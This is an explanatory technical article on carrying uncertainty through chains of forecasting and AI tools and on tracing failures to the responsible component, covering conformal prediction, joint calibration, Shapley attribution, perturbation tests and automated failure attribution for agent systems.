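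Once someone finds a fault, users need to know which later results contain it. The "Kotz-Wenz" label helped because it stayed attached to the numbers as they moved downstream. But anyone could download Phase V, and a notice on a website reaches only those who return to it. Each tool in a chain could instead send the name and version of every upstream tool with each prediction, and each developer could keep a list of the programs that receive its output. Developers could then pass corrections down the same chain as the original numbers.

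The label also has to show whether a result is disputed or withdrawn. Almost four months passed between the first critique and the retraction. A program that checked only for retractions would have kept using the damage function throughout that time, while one that stopped at the first criticism could be shut down by a mistaken objection. A sensible rule for disputed inputs is to keep running but also calculate the result with at least one alternative, as the Bank of England later did.

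Deleting a faulty link can introduce a new error. If the Bank had removed the damage function without replacing it, it would have assumed that warming costs nothing. It could substitute other estimates because the damage function was a separate step. If a developer had instead trained a forecasting tool on Phase V results, the faulty estimates would have affected the tool's internal settings, and the developer would probably have to retrain it on corrected data. Any tool trained on that tool's output might need retraining too.

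AI-built chains would make this record-keeping harder because they can change so often. Almost 16 months passed between the paper's publication and the first critique. The invented electricity supplier, which replaces each of its three tools every two weeks, would have changed its chain about 100 times in that period. To find out which past forecasts were wrong, it would need the exact version of every tool for each day, as well as the inputs it saved for testing new tools. With both, it could recalculate 16 months of prices far sooner than NGFS could replace its scenarios. It would still have to find the power contracts it had signed based on the old forecasts, and it could no longer cancel some of them.

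## How can uncertainty be carried through to the final prediction?

The records that let a supplier recalculate old forecasts after a fault can also help it calculate a sound interval for tomorrow's price. Four methods can produce such an interval: running simulated cases through the whole chain, measuring how the tools' errors relate, calculating a bound that holds regardless of how those errors relate, and calibrating the final price directly against outcomes.

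Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that errors in the temperature tool shift the final price by €4.50 per megawatt-hour, and that errors starting in the demand tool and errors starting in the price tool each shift it by €9. These figures are standard deviations of normal, unbiased errors. Suppose also that every pair of these price shifts has a correlation of 0.3. The price error then has a standard deviation of €16.70, so the correct 95% interval is the forecast ± €33.

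| Method | 95% interval | What the supplier needs | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price tool's own errors only | ± €18 | Past errors of one tool | It ignores everything upstream |
| Simulated cases | ± €26 if each tool's error is drawn separately, ± €33 if they are drawn together | Tools it can run hundreds of times | It omits anything nobody varied |
| Joint error records | ± €33 | Several hundred days with every tool's error | The relation between errors changes |
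| Bound for any dependence | ± €54 | Separate test results for each tool | The interval is too wide to use |
| Direct calibration | ± €33 | Past final forecasts and outcomes | The future stops resembling the past |

People designed the chains in the experiments below, although several of them contain language models.

### Keeping simulated cases together

In the first method, the temperature tool produces, for example, 200 possible evenings. The program runs the demand tool once for each evening and adds a random error typical of that tool to each result. It then does the same with the price tool, using the 200 demand figures. The middle 190 prices form the 95% interval. Only five prices lie beyond each end, so a supplier that needs precise limits would have to run a few thousand cases.

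The values from each simulated evening have to stay together through the whole chain. Suppose the price tool also uses wind power. Half of the simulated evenings are cold and still, with 33 GW of demand and 3 GW of wind, and half are mild and windy, with 27 GW and 7 GW. Other power stations must then supply either 30 or 20 GW, with equal chances. If a program shuffles the wind figures before they reach the price tool, the amount needed from other stations becomes 30, 26, 24 or 20 GW, all equally likely, and the chance of the expensive 30 GW case falls from one-half to one-quarter.

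If the program draws the three tools' own errors separately, it loses the correlation between them, and the resulting interval of ± €26 covers only 89% of outcomes. It can preserve the correlation by picking a past day at random and using all three tools' errors from that day.

The main drawback of simulation is computing time. With 200 cases and three tools, every forecast takes 600 runs. Replacing a slow tool with an emulator reduces that time but brings back the risk of bad extrapolation. But simulation handles curved relationships and thresholds that simple formulas get wrong.

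### A test in particle physics

*Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN, a geometric deep learning tracking pipeline* (Péron, Calafiura and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a chain that reconstructs particles' paths from the points where they hit a detector. ACORN first links points that might belong to the same particle. A filter scores the links and drops the unlikely ones, a neural network scores the rest, and a rule-based program joins the surviving links into tracks.

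The researchers used Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off about a tenth of a network's units at random in each run to imitate a set of slightly different networks. They ran the filter 100 times this way and sent each result through the same unchanged neural network, so any variation in that network's scores came from the filter. This variation was about as large as the variation from the neural network itself, which means the filter contributed roughly half of the total uncertainty.

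This split follows a general rule. The variance of a tool's output is the average variance it would have with a fixed input, plus the variance of its average output as the input changes. If the errors in the electricity example were unrelated, the first part would be 81 and the second 101, so 56% of the price tool's variance would come from its input. Péron and colleagues found no usable formula for either part in a real neural network, so they relied on repeated runs.

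They then ran the filter, the network and the track builder 100 times, with a new random version of the filter and network each time. The chain reconstructed about 94.4% of the particles, and this share varied by only about 0.05%. That is reassuring about the overall rate, but we can infer little from it about any single track, because the share is an average over roughly 58,500 particles. Even if each particle independently had a 94.4% chance of being reconstructed, the share would vary by only about 0.1%. The researchers also kept the first linking step unchanged across runs, and they used a public test dataset instead of data from the ATLAS experiment, for which they intend the method.

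The neural network was badly underconfident and gave low scores to many true links. This hardly mattered, because the researchers had tuned the track builder to those scores and set its main cut-off at 0.01. Recalibrating the network and retuning the cut-offs raised the share of reconstructed particles only from 94.4% to 94.5%, although false tracks fell from 0.7% to 0.4%. A downstream tool can therefore work with miscalibrated input if its developer knows about the fault. But if someone installed the recalibrated network and kept the old cut-off, the track builder would accept links with as little as a 1% chance of being real.

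### Recording errors side by side

To measure how the tools' errors relate, the supplier reruns the chain after each evening, giving the demand tool the actual temperature and the price tool the actual demand. The errors that remain come from the tools themselves. After several hundred evenings, the supplier can calculate the correlations between these errors and use them in the variance formula, as in Baral's test of joint estimates, or draw whole days of errors for a simulation.

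*Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (Zhang, Amin and Perakis, 2025) uses such records without estimating a correlation. Suppose the actual price is €110. The price tool predicts €104 when given the actual demand and €92 when given the forecast demand. Its own error is €6 and the total error is €18, so the demand forecast added €12. Repeating this over many evenings produces a list of the tool's own errors and a list of the changes caused by the demand forecast.

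The interval's half-width is *a* times a high value from the upstream list plus *b* times a high value from the tool's own list. Setting both weights to 1 is safe but usually makes the interval too wide, because the two parts are rarely large on the same evening. So the method tries many pairs of smaller weights on separate data and keeps only those that pass a strict test of coverage. If no pair passes, it gives no interval, a sign to the user that the chain may need retraining.

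Joint records can also mislead. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) studied a chain that sorts network traffic into broad categories and then identifies the type of attack. When the category limited the attack types the second stage could choose from, a mistake at the first stage forced one at the second, and the correlation between their failures was close to 1. When the second stage had an independent task, the correlation ranged from 0 to 0.78.

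Comparing the tools two at a time is not enough to find the chance that at least one fails. Li proves this with two invented situations for three tools:

| Tools that fail together | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 4% |
| Exactly one | 0% | 69% |
| Exactly two | 69% | 0% |
| All three | 4% | 27% |

In both A and B, each tool fails half the time and each pair fails together 27% of the time, but the chance that at least one tool fails is 73% in A and 96% in B. The supplier therefore has to record all three tools on the same evenings.

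### Calibrating the final price directly

If the supplier cares only about the final price, it can treat the whole chain as one tool and apply conformal prediction:

1. Collect past evenings with both a final price forecast and an actual price, leaving out any that helped to build or choose the tools.
2. Calculate the size of each error, ignoring its sign.
3. Sort the *n* errors from smallest to largest.
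4. For a 95% interval, multiply *n* + 1 by 0.95, round up, and take the error in that position.
5. Add this error to the new forecast and subtract it to get the ends of the interval.

With 99 past evenings, the cut-off is the 95th smallest error. If those evenings and tomorrow are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 100 would have been equally likely, tomorrow's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 95 of them it is no larger than the cut-off. The method makes no assumption about bias, the shape of the errors, their dependence or the number of tools. A 95% interval needs at least 19 past evenings, because with fewer the cut-off's rank would exceed the number of past errors.

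The 95% coverage is an average over all the sets of evenings that the supplier might have collected. With one set of 99, the true coverage could easily be 91% or 98%. It is also an average over evenings that are easy and hard to predict, and this basic version gives every evening's interval the same width. To adapt the width, the supplier can divide each past error by the spread of that evening's simulated prices before sorting, then multiply the cut-off by tomorrow's spread. The width then varies with the simulated spread but is still calibrated against real prices.

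### Covering every stage or only the last one

A supplier that only buys power can ignore a wrong temperature forecast if the actual price falls within the predicted interval. But a grid operator might start a reserve station because of the demand forecast and set the station's output using the price forecast, so it needs both demand and price to fall within their predicted intervals on the same evening.

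Separate coverage guarantees weaken quickly when a user needs all of them to hold at once. If five stages each have 95% coverage and fail independently, all five intervals hold with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. In the worst case, no two stages ever fail together, and the probability drops to 75%. A simple fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed failure rate among the stages. To keep the total at or below 5%, each of the five stages is allowed 1% and so needs 99% coverage.

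Using 99% intervals at each of the five stages adds little unnecessary coverage if the failures are independent, since 0.99⁵ is 95.1%. If all the tools fail on the same difficult evenings, the extra coverage is wasted, because 95% intervals at each stage would have been enough. With normal errors, a 99% interval is 31% wider than a 95% one. Conformal prediction needs at least 99 past cases to produce a 99% interval.

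*ConRAD* (2026) split the permitted risk equally across three-step searches of a knowledge database. The searches were supposed to find 90% of the right answers and found 97.6%, but the looser cut-offs let in so many wrong answers that only 23% of the results were right.

Some chains stop early on easy cases. In a cascade of language models, a cheap model answers the questions it can and passes on the rest. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) points out that a stage's contribution to the total risk is the share of all questions that it answers incorrectly. If the cheap model answers 60% of questions and gets 5% of those wrong, it adds 3 percentage points to the system's error rate. A stronger model that answers the other 40% with the same error rate adds 2 points.

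### PASC: one cut-off for every stage

*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) calibrates all the stages together. In the electricity chain, the supplier would divide each tool's error by the usual spread of that tool's errors and keep the largest of the three scaled errors for each past evening. Applying conformal prediction to these largest errors gives one cut-off shared by all the tools. All three intervals contain the true values exactly when the largest scaled error is no higher than the cut-off, so a single guarantee covers the whole chain.

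Kotte tested PASC on three language tools. The first finds names in text, the second links each name to a database entry, and the third assigns it to one of 18 types. The calibration set had 1,000 news examples, and each test set had 500 examples. The table gives the reported coverage of all three stages together.

| Method | News, 90% target | News, 80% target | Twitter, 90% target | Wikipedia, 90% target |
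|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calibration | 86.5% | 65.7% | 64.8% | 59.0% |
| Bonferroni | 93.4% | 88.7% | 100% | 100% |
| PASC | 96.4% | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |

At the 90% target on news, the methods allowed the same average number of possible answers, so PASC's higher figure did not come from longer lists. In a six-stage simulation, calibrating each stage separately covered all six stages only about 53% of the time, as expected from 0.9⁶.

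However, these figures do not show how often the true answers were covered. PASC's theorem requires scores that measure how unusual the true answer is, but the experiment scored each model's own top answer. A case counted as covered if the models were confident enough at every stage, even if they were wrong. The 100% results on Twitter and Wikipedia may mean only that the cut-off was so loose that no case exceeded it. The theorem is sound, but a test that uses the true answers is needed to show whether it benefits real chains.

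### When nobody has tested the whole chain

Sometimes the only records come from separate tests. One company may have compared the demand tool with actual demand, while another tested the price tool with correct demand on different days. Gong and colleagues, whose 2023 paper is an early statement of the problem, built a bound for this situation:

1. On the demand tool's test days, run the price tool with the forecast demand and again with the actual demand, and record how far apart the two prices are.
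2. On the price tool's test days, record its errors when it receives the actual demand.
3. For a 90% interval, choose a limit for each list so that the shares of cases beyond the two limits add up to 10%.
4. Add the two limits. Repeat with other ways of dividing the 10%, and keep the smallest total.

The final error can exceed the sum of the limits only if at least one part exceeds its own limit, which happens in at most 10% of cases, however the parts' errors are related. In the three-tool example, dividing a 5% chance of exceeding a limit equally among the three parts sets each limit at 2.39 standard deviations. The limits add up to ±€54, which allows for large errors that are all in the same direction.

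The bound, unlike whole-system calibration, needs no tests of the connected system, but it produced much wider intervals in the same two experiments.

| Method, 90% target | Simulation: coverage | Simulation: width | Photographs: coverage | Photographs: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-system calibration | 89.8% | 1.10 | 90.9% | 1.14 |
| Bound | 99.7% | 2.01 | 99.6% | 1.50 |
| Bound within groups of similar cases | 94.5% | 1.37 | 90.8% | 1.22 |

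Zhang and colleagues also found that Gong's method covered more cases than its target in every setting they tried. The grouped version gives narrower intervals because it compares only cases with similar intermediate values, such as demand. But the groups had about ten records each, and under the paper's formula, two groups of ten are too small to give a finite 90% interval. The grouped version's coverage was therefore observed in experiments but is not guaranteed. Coverage also fell below 90% when the researchers used too many groups.

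A few records of how often two tools miss together can tighten the bound on how often at least one tool misses. If three tools each miss on 5% of evenings, at least one misses on no more than 15% of evenings. Li shows that a safe calculation lowers this bound by subtracting only enough pairwise overlaps to connect all the tools without forming a loop. With three tools, that means two overlaps. If the tools always miss on the same evenings, each overlap is 5%, and the bound falls to 5%, which is the true figure. Subtracting all three overlaps would wrongly give 0%.

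Measuring a small overlap takes many cases. If two tools miss together on 1% of evenings, the supplier needs about 300 evenings for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. In Li's tests with six language models, directly counting cases where either stage failed gave a limit 13.7% tighter than Bonferroni when the audit was large enough. Combining separate limits for each stage with a measured overlap gave a limit only 0.6% tighter than Bonferroni on average. Li therefore prefers joint calibration, as in PASC, whenever the scores for every stage are available on the same cases.

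### What the number refers to

All four methods assume that the next tool interprets an uncertainty figure correctly. Xia and colleagues use an invented office assistant to show how the figure's meaning can change as it passes between tools. An employee asks whether a contractor can have an exception to the rules on buying laptops. The assistant finds rules for employees but little about contractors.

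| Step | What the uncertainty is about | How someone uses it |
|---|---|---|
| The language model scores its draft | The draft answer | To guide its own writing |
| The software receives the score | The draft answer | To decide whether to continue or ask a person |
| The employee sees a warning | Whether the rules found are enough for a decision | To judge whether to rely on the answer |
| Managers review many such cases | Whether the assistant is fit for this type of question | To set limits on its use |

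These changes are reasonable if the assistant keeps track of them. Problems arise when a later user treats a score for one draft as evidence about the whole assistant, or when software uses a rough warning signal as a strict pass mark. In the electricity chain, a label of "90%" might mean that the temperature interval has 90% coverage. If the demand tool treats it as a 90% chance that its own output is right, even a perfectly calibrated number becomes misleading. Each handover should therefore include the event the number refers to, the cases used for calibration, and the tool's version.

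How a downstream system uses an uncertainty estimate matters as much as the estimate itself. Deglurkar and colleagues tested two ways for a self-driving system to respond to the same measure of uncertainty about another vehicle's path. When the planner responded by keeping a greater distance, its safety cost, which is lower when the car stays farther from others, fell from 0.46 to −2.63. When it responded by keeping to its lane and giving less weight to possible collisions, the cost rose to 8.28. On a broader score that included progress and steering comfort, the second response did better than the first.

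Xia and colleagues list several guarantees that nobody has yet proved for mixed systems of this kind. Researchers do not know in general when a score stays calibrated after software combines it with others, when it keeps both its calibration and its intended meaning as it passes between models, or when it remains valid after storage or conversion. PASC and Li's bounds cover part of the first problem, for fixed chains with failures defined in advance. They do not check whether a downstream tool interprets those failures correctly.

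### Do future cases resemble the calibration cases?

Conformal prediction fails if the new cases differ from those used for calibration, and Gong and colleagues tested this only partly in their main experiments. They divided their photographs at random, so the calibration and test images came from the same ten buildings. Their results do not show whether the intervals would be reliable in other buildings.

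Kotte's results suggest that even the news examples used for calibration and testing were not interchangeable. With the original split, the first stage's coverage was only 86.0% against a target of 90%. When Kotte pooled the examples and reshuffled them, coverage averaged 90.2%, as expected. The test examples were probably harder than the calibration examples, which may also explain why PASC reached only 76.6% against a target of 80%.

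Li found a much larger failure after calibrating traffic classifiers on one dataset and using them on another. The classifiers' prediction sets never contained the right answer, even though one classifier's top answer was right 78% of the time. Between 96 and 100% of the sets were empty, so an operator could have noticed the problem without knowing any right answers. An electricity price interval gives no such warning, because it always contains some prices.

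Recalibrating as new outcomes arrive can help keep prediction intervals reliable when conditions change. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a chain that forecasts US car industry indicators six months ahead and then uses them to predict used-car prices. In 2020, the pandemic disrupted production and prices rose steeply. Their method used the latest 40 months of data and gave more weight to whichever stage's errors had grown. Its 80% intervals remained more reliable than those of three other adaptive methods, though they were also wider, averaging 19.0 compared with 15.7 to 18.5. The advantage was smaller in tests where the change affected the whole chain.

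### After someone replaces a tool

Replacing a tool also makes past errors an unreliable guide to future ones, and adaptive methods may adjust too slowly. One common rule lowers the permitted miss rate after every miss and raises it slightly after every success. With a 5% target and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the permitted rate by 0.95 percentage points and a success raises it by 0.05 points. Suppose a new demand tool reduces the price interval's coverage from 95% to 80%, and the supplier replaces the tool again two weeks later. The interval would miss about three times in those two weeks, which would lower the permitted rate to 2.7% and widen the interval by about 13%. It would need to be 53% wider to restore 95% coverage.

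Replaying saved days, as described earlier, is faster because the supplier can calculate a new conformal cut-off from the replayed errors before the switch. Replay works less well in a loop. If factories cut their demand in response to the old price forecast, the saved demand figures reflect that response, and nobody knows how the factories would have reacted to the new forecast. The supplier could use the wider bound until enough live prices arrive, and limit how much power it buys based on the new chain.

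### When the outcome comes too late or never

Nobody can yet calibrate a forecast for the 2080s against its outcome, and some outcomes can never be observed. If governments adopt a climate policy, for example, no one will see the damage that would have occurred without it. Researchers can still simulate the uncertainty or put bounds on it, but both methods depend on assumptions that they can't check against the final outcome.

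Researchers can test part of such a chain by giving a river model measured rainfall and comparing its output with the actual flow. They can also build the whole chain from data up to 1990 and check its predictions against the following decades, although this tests the chain only under the warming that has already occurred. To test it under larger changes, they can treat one climate model's future as the truth, build the chain from the other models, and count how often its intervals contain that future. This can reveal intervals that are too narrow to cover the differences between models, but not an error that all the models share.

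Passing these tests does not make the final range a calibrated 95% interval. A more accurate label would be "95% of simulated outcomes," followed by the emissions pathway and the models that produced them. The label has to be passed along with the numbers, because a downstream program would otherwise treat a range for the 2080s as no less reliable than a price interval that the supplier can check every day.

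## How can a failure be traced to the tool that caused it?

If a supplier's price forecasts start to fail, checking each tool separately may not reveal which one to repair. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a question-answering system whose quality fell for 11 days while every check on its parts passed. The system's retriever finds relevant documents, and its generator, a language model, writes an answer from them.

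The system's F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.59. F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of what a system returns that is right, with recall (*R*), the share of the right material that it returns:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

For example, a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.84 give 0.82, while 0.50 and 0.72 give 0.59.

The cause lay at the boundary between the parts. The retriever turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looks for documents whose embeddings resemble the question's. When software rebuilt the document index, it standardized the embeddings differently, which shifted the similarity scores and left 40% of the retriever's top-ranked documents irrelevant. The generator still wrote confident answers from them. The checks measured speed, error messages and running time, which all stayed normal.

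### What 150 incidents can show

Paul and Nandy collected 97 incidents from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 anonymized incidents from companies. The systems contain language models, but people built them. Each incident had to involve at least two AI components, have a documented cause, and either affect users or trigger an alert to an engineer. Two researchers classified the incidents by the boundary where the failure began.

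| Where the failure began | Incidents | A common form |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | An index no longer matches the current data or model |
| Generation | 31 | A language model invents facts when its documents are poor |
| Outside tools | 29 | One slow service delays everything that waits for it |
| Coordination | 28 | A program repeats a failed step endlessly |
| Integration | 24 | Two parts store the same value in different formats |

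In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output that passed its checks. Engineers took an average of 4.2 days to notice these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

The sample is better evidence that such failures happen than of how common they are. The company reports came from a small number of organizations, and most of the open-source ones involved two related families of software. The sample also left out every failure that nobody traced, because each case needed a documented cause. In one example, a threshold supposedly changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 between two programs, and the mismatch removed 23% of the results. This cannot have happened quite as described, because standard 64-bit arithmetic stores both figures as the same number. The programs must have compared them in some other form, such as text.

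### Replacing an output with the true value

The most direct way to trace an error is to remove possible causes one at a time:

1. Rerun the chain with its saved inputs and confirm that it produces the same bad forecast.
2. Replace the first tool's output with the true value, rerun everything downstream, and record how much the final error shrinks.
3. Do the same for each later tool in turn.
4. Assign the error that remains to the last tool.

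In the earlier example, the price forecast was €18 too low, and €12 of that came from the demand forecast. Suppose replacing the forecast temperature with the actual temperature removes €4 of the error. The temperature tool then accounts for €4, the demand tool for the other €8 and the price tool for the remaining €6. But if the supplier had put in the actual demand first, that would have removed the full €12. Correcting the temperature afterward would have changed nothing, because the price tool would no longer have been using the demand tool's output.

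In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) used replacement on a human-built system that writes captions for images. A detector lists the objects it detects, a language model writes 500 possible captions, and a ranking tool picks one. These outputs have no recorded true values, so the researchers paid people to correct them for 1,000 images. Correcting the detector's output improved the system by 18%, compared with 3% for the language model's and 27% for the ranking tool's. The designers had expected the detector to matter more than the ranking tool.

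Some captions became worse after a correction. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When people corrected the list, the language model assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses and wrote about a person instead. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) argues that it can be hard to blame a single component, using the caption "a blender sitting on top of a cake" as an example. The detector had listed a blender that was not there but gave it a low score, the language model had written an implausible sentence, and the ranking tool had chosen it.

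### When only the combination fails

Replacement can give contradictory answers when two errors cause a failure together. Suppose a program starts a reserve power station if demand minus wind power will exceed 32 GW. One evening, the demand tool forecasts 34.5 GW when the true figure is 36, and the wind tool forecasts 3.5 GW when the true figure is 2. If the station stays off when the grid needs it, the operator must buy €100,000 of emergency power.

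| Demand used | Wind used | Power needed from other stations | Reserve station | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, 36 GW | True, 2 GW | 34 GW | Starts | €0 |
| Forecast, 34.5 GW | True, 2 GW | 32.5 GW | Starts | €0 |
| True, 36 GW | Forecast, 3.5 GW | 32.5 GW | Starts | €0 |
| Forecast, 34.5 GW | Forecast, 3.5 GW | 31 GW | Stays off | €100,000 |

The errors in the demand and wind forecasts do harm only when they occur together. If an investigator starts from the evening of the failure and corrects either forecast, all the harm disappears, so whichever tool is corrected first looks entirely responsible.

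The Shapley value, a method from game theory, removes this dependence on order by averaging over every possible order. Let *v*(*S*) be the extra cost when only the tools in the set *S* use their own forecasts and all others receive true values. With *k* tools, the share of tool *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = (1/*k*!) × the sum, over all *k*! orders, of [*v*(earlier tools and *i*) − *v*(earlier tools)]

Adding the demand error first, to a correct calculation, costs nothing, while adding it after the wind error costs €100,000. The demand tool's share is the average over the two orders, €50,000, and the wind tool's share is the same. Shares calculated this way always add up to the total cost.

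*Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (Mei and Lin, 2026) applies Shapley attribution to banks' forecasts of loan losses. Its simplest example multiplies price by volume. The model predicts 16 sales at $2 each, or $32, and the actual result is 10 sales at $1 each, or $10. Correcting the price first assigns $16 of the $22 gap to price and $6 to volume, while correcting the volume first assigns $10 to price and $12 to volume. The Shapley shares are the averages, $13 for price and $9 for volume.

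An exact calculation for *k* tools needs a result for every combination of forecast and true values, or 2*ᵏ* results. Three tools need eight, ten need 1,024, and twenty need more than a million. For a portfolio of 40,000 loans over 24 months, Mei and Lin could calculate each result in no more than two seconds because they only had to recombine stored figures. If the downstream tools have to run again for every combination, the investigator may have to use a random sample of orders instead.

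### Contribution and fault

A Shapley share measures how much a tool contributed to an error, which can differ from how badly it performed. Suppose the wind tool's forecast had a stated standard deviation of 2 GW and the demand tool's had one of 0.4 GW. The same 1.5 GW error from each would be ordinary for the wind tool but almost four standard deviations for the demand tool. Their shares would still be equal, although only the demand tool's error suggests a defect.

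The program that controls the reserve station gets no share of the blame, because the calculation never replaced it. Yet the program treated two uncertain forecasts as exact, and a safety margin of 2 GW would have prevented the failure. The result therefore depends on which parts the investigator includes.

Comparing a tool's output with true values also holds it to a standard that no forecast can meet. Replacing its output with a good alternative tool's output would show how much of the error was avoidable. Another problem is that some true values never become known. A bank learns what share of a loan it loses only if the borrower defaults, so Mei and Lin use the model's own figure for all other loans. Their method therefore attributes no error on those loans to the tool that predicts this share, even if its predictions were poor.

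### Disturbing an input and following the change

An investigator without true values can instead change an input slightly and watch which outputs change. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, tested this on a human-built system that inspects railways. A detector finds objects in a camera image and sends some of them to five specialized classifiers, such as one that reads speed signs. SETA works as follows:

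1. Run the system on a normal image and save every tool's output.
2. Add fog, snow, blur or another disturbance, and run it again.
3. Test each tool against simple rules. For example, the detector must not find new objects, and a classifier must give the same label as before.
4. Among the runs in which any tool broke a rule, count how often each tool did so.
5. Divide each tool's count by the total for all tools.

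In fog, the detector scored 0.45, the speed-sign classifier 0.30 and the main-signal classifier 0.10. The other three classifiers never ran during the tests. The detector scored highest under all ten disturbances in the results, so it would be a reasonable place to start.

The exact scores are harder to trust. Step 5 should make them add up to 1, but the published totals range from about 0.10 to 1.05. The counting rule can also penalize the wrong tool. If fog makes the detector miss a speed sign, the speed-sign classifier never runs, and SETA counts the missing run against the classifier as well.

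In a check with three separate image classifiers, SETA estimated each one's accuracy to within two percentage points. It ranked a custom-built classifier as the worst, but VGG16 was slightly less accurate, at 79.84% compared with 80.00%. Chowdhury and D'Souza describe their scores as correlations, not proof of cause. A tool that gives the same wrong answer with and without fog would pass every test.

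### How far a change travels

*QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026) measures the change at every link. It divides the size of the change in a downstream output by the size of the change upstream, so a ratio above 1 means the link amplifies changes. The ratio resembles the elasticity of a predictive tool, but it also works for text and categories. For instance, a changed category counts as a change of 1, and the difference between two lists of documents is the share of documents they do not have in common.

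The study covered more than 8,200 recorded runs from two human-built chat systems in business use, called P and Q, and a public question-answering program. In System P, two of six links amplified changes on average and four damped them. Multiplying the ratios along a path predicted the measured effect to within about 4%, which supports the multiplication rule for chains.

When System P's rewriting tool rephrased a question differently, the search results changed by an average of 1.13 times as much as the question did, but the median ratio was only 0.65. Most changes shrank, while a few grew as much as sevenfold because they crossed a threshold at which one different word brought in different documents.

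Some of the high ratios probably do not measure amplification. The researchers compared repeated runs on the same question, so a downstream tool whose output varies even when its input is the same also raises the ratio. In the public program, the link from the first search query to the second had a ratio of 3.2. But the second query differed by an average of 0.28 even when the first was identical, compared with 0.31 over all pairs of runs, so most of the variation started in the second query. The ratios of up to 9 in System Q may have the same problem, but the paper doesn't include the figures needed to check.

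Deliberate disturbances give stronger evidence. When the researchers changed the rewriting tool's instructions, 37.5% of System P's runs took a different route through the program, compared with 12.9% in ordinary repeated runs. Part of that rise comes from testing on 115 questions that were already close to a change of route. Changing a label in another tool diverted almost the same share of runs, 36.5%, but by a different mechanism. The planning tool's output changed by only about 0.01 after the instruction change and by 0.27 after the label change. The two causes could not have been distinguished from the final answers alone.

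The measurements also led to repairs. System Q's ranking tool varied more than any other part, but the variation had little effect on the next tool's output. After the team removed the ranking tool, answers became better and faster, though the paper gives no figures for the improvement. In System P, three tools appeared to perform badly because someone had raised the number of retrieved documents from 10 to 20 without updating the expected answers. The fault was in the test data, so repairing any of the three tools would have wasted effort.

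### Swapping versions

If a chain worked last month and fails today, the investigator can rerun a failed case with one tool at a time restored to its old version. This test doesn't require knowing the true values, so climate researchers could use it to explain why two releases of a chain disagree about the 2080s, though not to determine which release was right. Mei and Lin note that their method can divide the difference between two versions in the same way it divides a forecast error.

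Binary search can quickly find the change that caused a failure, even in a long history. The electricity supplier with 78 tool changes a year can test the version from the middle of the year, discard the half that cannot contain the first failure, and repeat. This will find the change in at most seven reruns, provided that a single change started the failure and it persisted in every later version.

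Swapping versions sometimes reveals that two tools are incompatible, not that one is faulty. In another of Paul and Nandy's incidents, a scheduled job rebuilt a document index with a new embedding model, while the tool that processed questions kept the old one. The average similarity between questions and documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41, and users got wrong answers for nine days. Either restoring the old index or updating the question tool would have solved the problem.

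A check at that boundary could have found the fault much sooner. In a six-part test system, Paul and Nandy set an alarm to go off whenever average similarity fell below 0.62, and also checked answers against the retrieved documents. These checks caught 73% of the silent faults they had deliberately introduced.

### How often do automated methods find the right part?

Reading the records of a failed run takes a long time, so developers increasingly ask a language model to find the mistake. Most tests of this method use AI agents that exchange text with one another. The measurements below are therefore only a rough guide to chains of predictive tools, which exchange numbers and are often easier to rerun.

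On *Who&When*, a 2025 collection of failures from 127 such systems, the best early methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same collection. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built a separate test from 220 failures with much fuller records.

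| Test | Right agent or component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| *Who&When*, best methods in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| *Who&When*, runs of about 9 steps, Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| *Who&When*, runs of about 29 steps, Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Newer models have improved, but the 82.1% is uncertain because it appears to represent 23 correct answers out of 28, which is compatible with a true rate between about 64% and 92%. Models also often come close without finding the exact step. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), GPT-5.5 named the right step in 21.9% of failed software tasks and came within three steps in 48.7%.

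A high score can also come from a shortcut. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step as the cause was right 67 to 96% of the time in their data. In most of these failures the agent gave up, and by convention that kind of failure is labeled near the end of the run. The researchers replayed 596 failed runs and found only 66 with an action that verifiably made success impossible. For those 66, naming the last step did little better than chance.

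Adding errors on purpose gives more certain labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), the collection *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each made by inserting an error into a successful run and confirming that the run then failed. But the inserted text can be easy to recognize. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a simple classifier that read one step at a time found the faulty step in 95 to 100% of runs from two of the agent systems. The classifier had probably learned what inserted errors look like, which would not help it find natural ones.

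Automated methods for tracing failures do worst when errors compound. *POIROT* (2026) placed several faults at once in a simulated clinic run by AI agents, and no method exceeded 29% accuracy. When a fault involved the first agent in the chain, a single language model found the exact set of faults in at most 2 of 60 trials. It usually named a later agent or reported no fault. A method in which the agents audit one another found the exact set in 15 of 60.

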